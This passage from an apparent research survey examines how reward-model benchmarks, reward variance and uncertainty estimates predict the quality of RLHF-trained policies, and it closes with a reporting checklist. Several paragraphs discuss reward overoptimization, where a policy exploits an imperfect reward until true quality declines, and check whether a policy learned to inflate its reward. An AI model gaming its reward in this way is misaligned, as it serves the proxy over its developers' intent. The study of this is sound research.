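With PPO, the benchmark was much less informative. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks, against 17 reward models. Weak reward models gave weaker policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of similar quality, at about 60. Results dropped when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, or when their training prompts differed. Some of the top reward models on the benchmark were among those that failed. Malik and colleagues report the same pattern for other benchmarks,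 with good correlations for best-of-n and low ones for RLHF. (PPE, one of the earlier benchmarks, also came with an analysis of results after RLHF.)

Each PPO run was scored at its best checkpoint, so a policy that peaked and then declined through overoptimization would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. Uncertainty penalties are meant to prevent that decline, so a study of them should also report the score at the final checkpoint.

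### Reward variance

Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to one prompt. Policy-gradient training reinforces responses that score above the others, so if all the likely responses get nearly the same score, there is little to reinforce, even if the scores are in the right order.

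The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

The experiment used several reward models to train Pythia-2.8B, which differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. Another reward model compressed the gold reward's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. All the reward models were first put on a common scale, because doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance.

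| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

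The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model outperformed the gold reward. Over longer training, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.40 for accuracy, and 0.94 for an average of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the squeezed reward, which nobody would use in practice. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, so the problem is specific to gradient-based training.

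Corrections for uncertainty can unintentionally change reward variance. Multiplying the running example's margins by 0.7 improved its calibration, but it would also halve the reward variance unless the training algorithm rescales rewards. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score as a penalty also reduces the variance, from 0.88 to 0.69 in the four-response example. If a penalized run learns more slowly and overoptimizes less, the lower variance may be the reason, and the uncertainty estimates may have contributed nothing.

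### Uncertainty measures and trained policies

The studies by Landesberg, Malik, Razin and their colleagues examine accuracy, score correlation or reward variance. Wen and colleagues include ECE, but only for margins. None of these studies tests whether an uncertainty score with a better AUROC, AURC or rank correlation leads to a better policy. *RewardUQ*, the most systematic comparison of uncertainty methods, deliberately left out downstream training.

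*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, and checks all 25,600 sampled answers in each run against an answer key. On these answers, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for a more conventional judge built on the same language model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy didn't learn to inflate the reward.

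This is good evidence that calibration can last through a training run, at least a short one with checkable answers. According to the paper, however, the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. In some groups of answers, both rewards gave the policy almost no usable signal, which fits the results on reward variance. The new reward also separated correct answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.956, so any improvement in the policy can't be credited to calibration alone.

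A cleaner experiment would keep one set of reward scores and vary only the uncertainty scores. The researchers would compute the measures for each uncertainty score on a test set, use that score as a penalty in training, and correlate the measures with the gold reward of the resulting policies. They would need a lot of uncertainty scores, because with ten, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9.

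### A minimum report

Anyone who claims that a reward model's uncertainty tracks its errors should be able to provide the following:

1. The definition of an error, the source of the reference labels or gold rewards, and an estimate of the flip rate.
2. The number of prompts, pairs and wrong verdicts, and the policy that produced the responses.
3. A table of correct and wrong verdicts at each level of uncertainty, like the one for the running example. Readers can use it to compute AUROC, selective risk and precision for themselves, and ECE too if it includes the confidence levels.
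4. The measure that fits the claimed use, with a confidence interval from resampling whole prompts.
5. The same measure for two free baselines, the score margin and the response length, on the same verdicts.
6. Separate results for each category and level of difficulty, and within-prompt results if the score will help choose between responses.
7. For use in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the signed gap and the coverage and width of the bounds on selected responses, at the intended n or at several training checkpoints. The gold reward should not come from the reward model's own training data.
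8. For any claim about better training, the gold reward of the final policies over several runs, with the penalty, without it, and with the uncertainty scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt.

The first five measures cost almost nothing beyond the test, except for the relabeling needed to estimate the flip rate. The last is expensive, but the shuffled runs are worth the money. Shuffling keeps the penalty's average size but removes its information about individual responses. If the shuffled penalty works as well as the real one, the benefit came from weakening or blurring the reward, and a developer could get it without estimating uncertainty.
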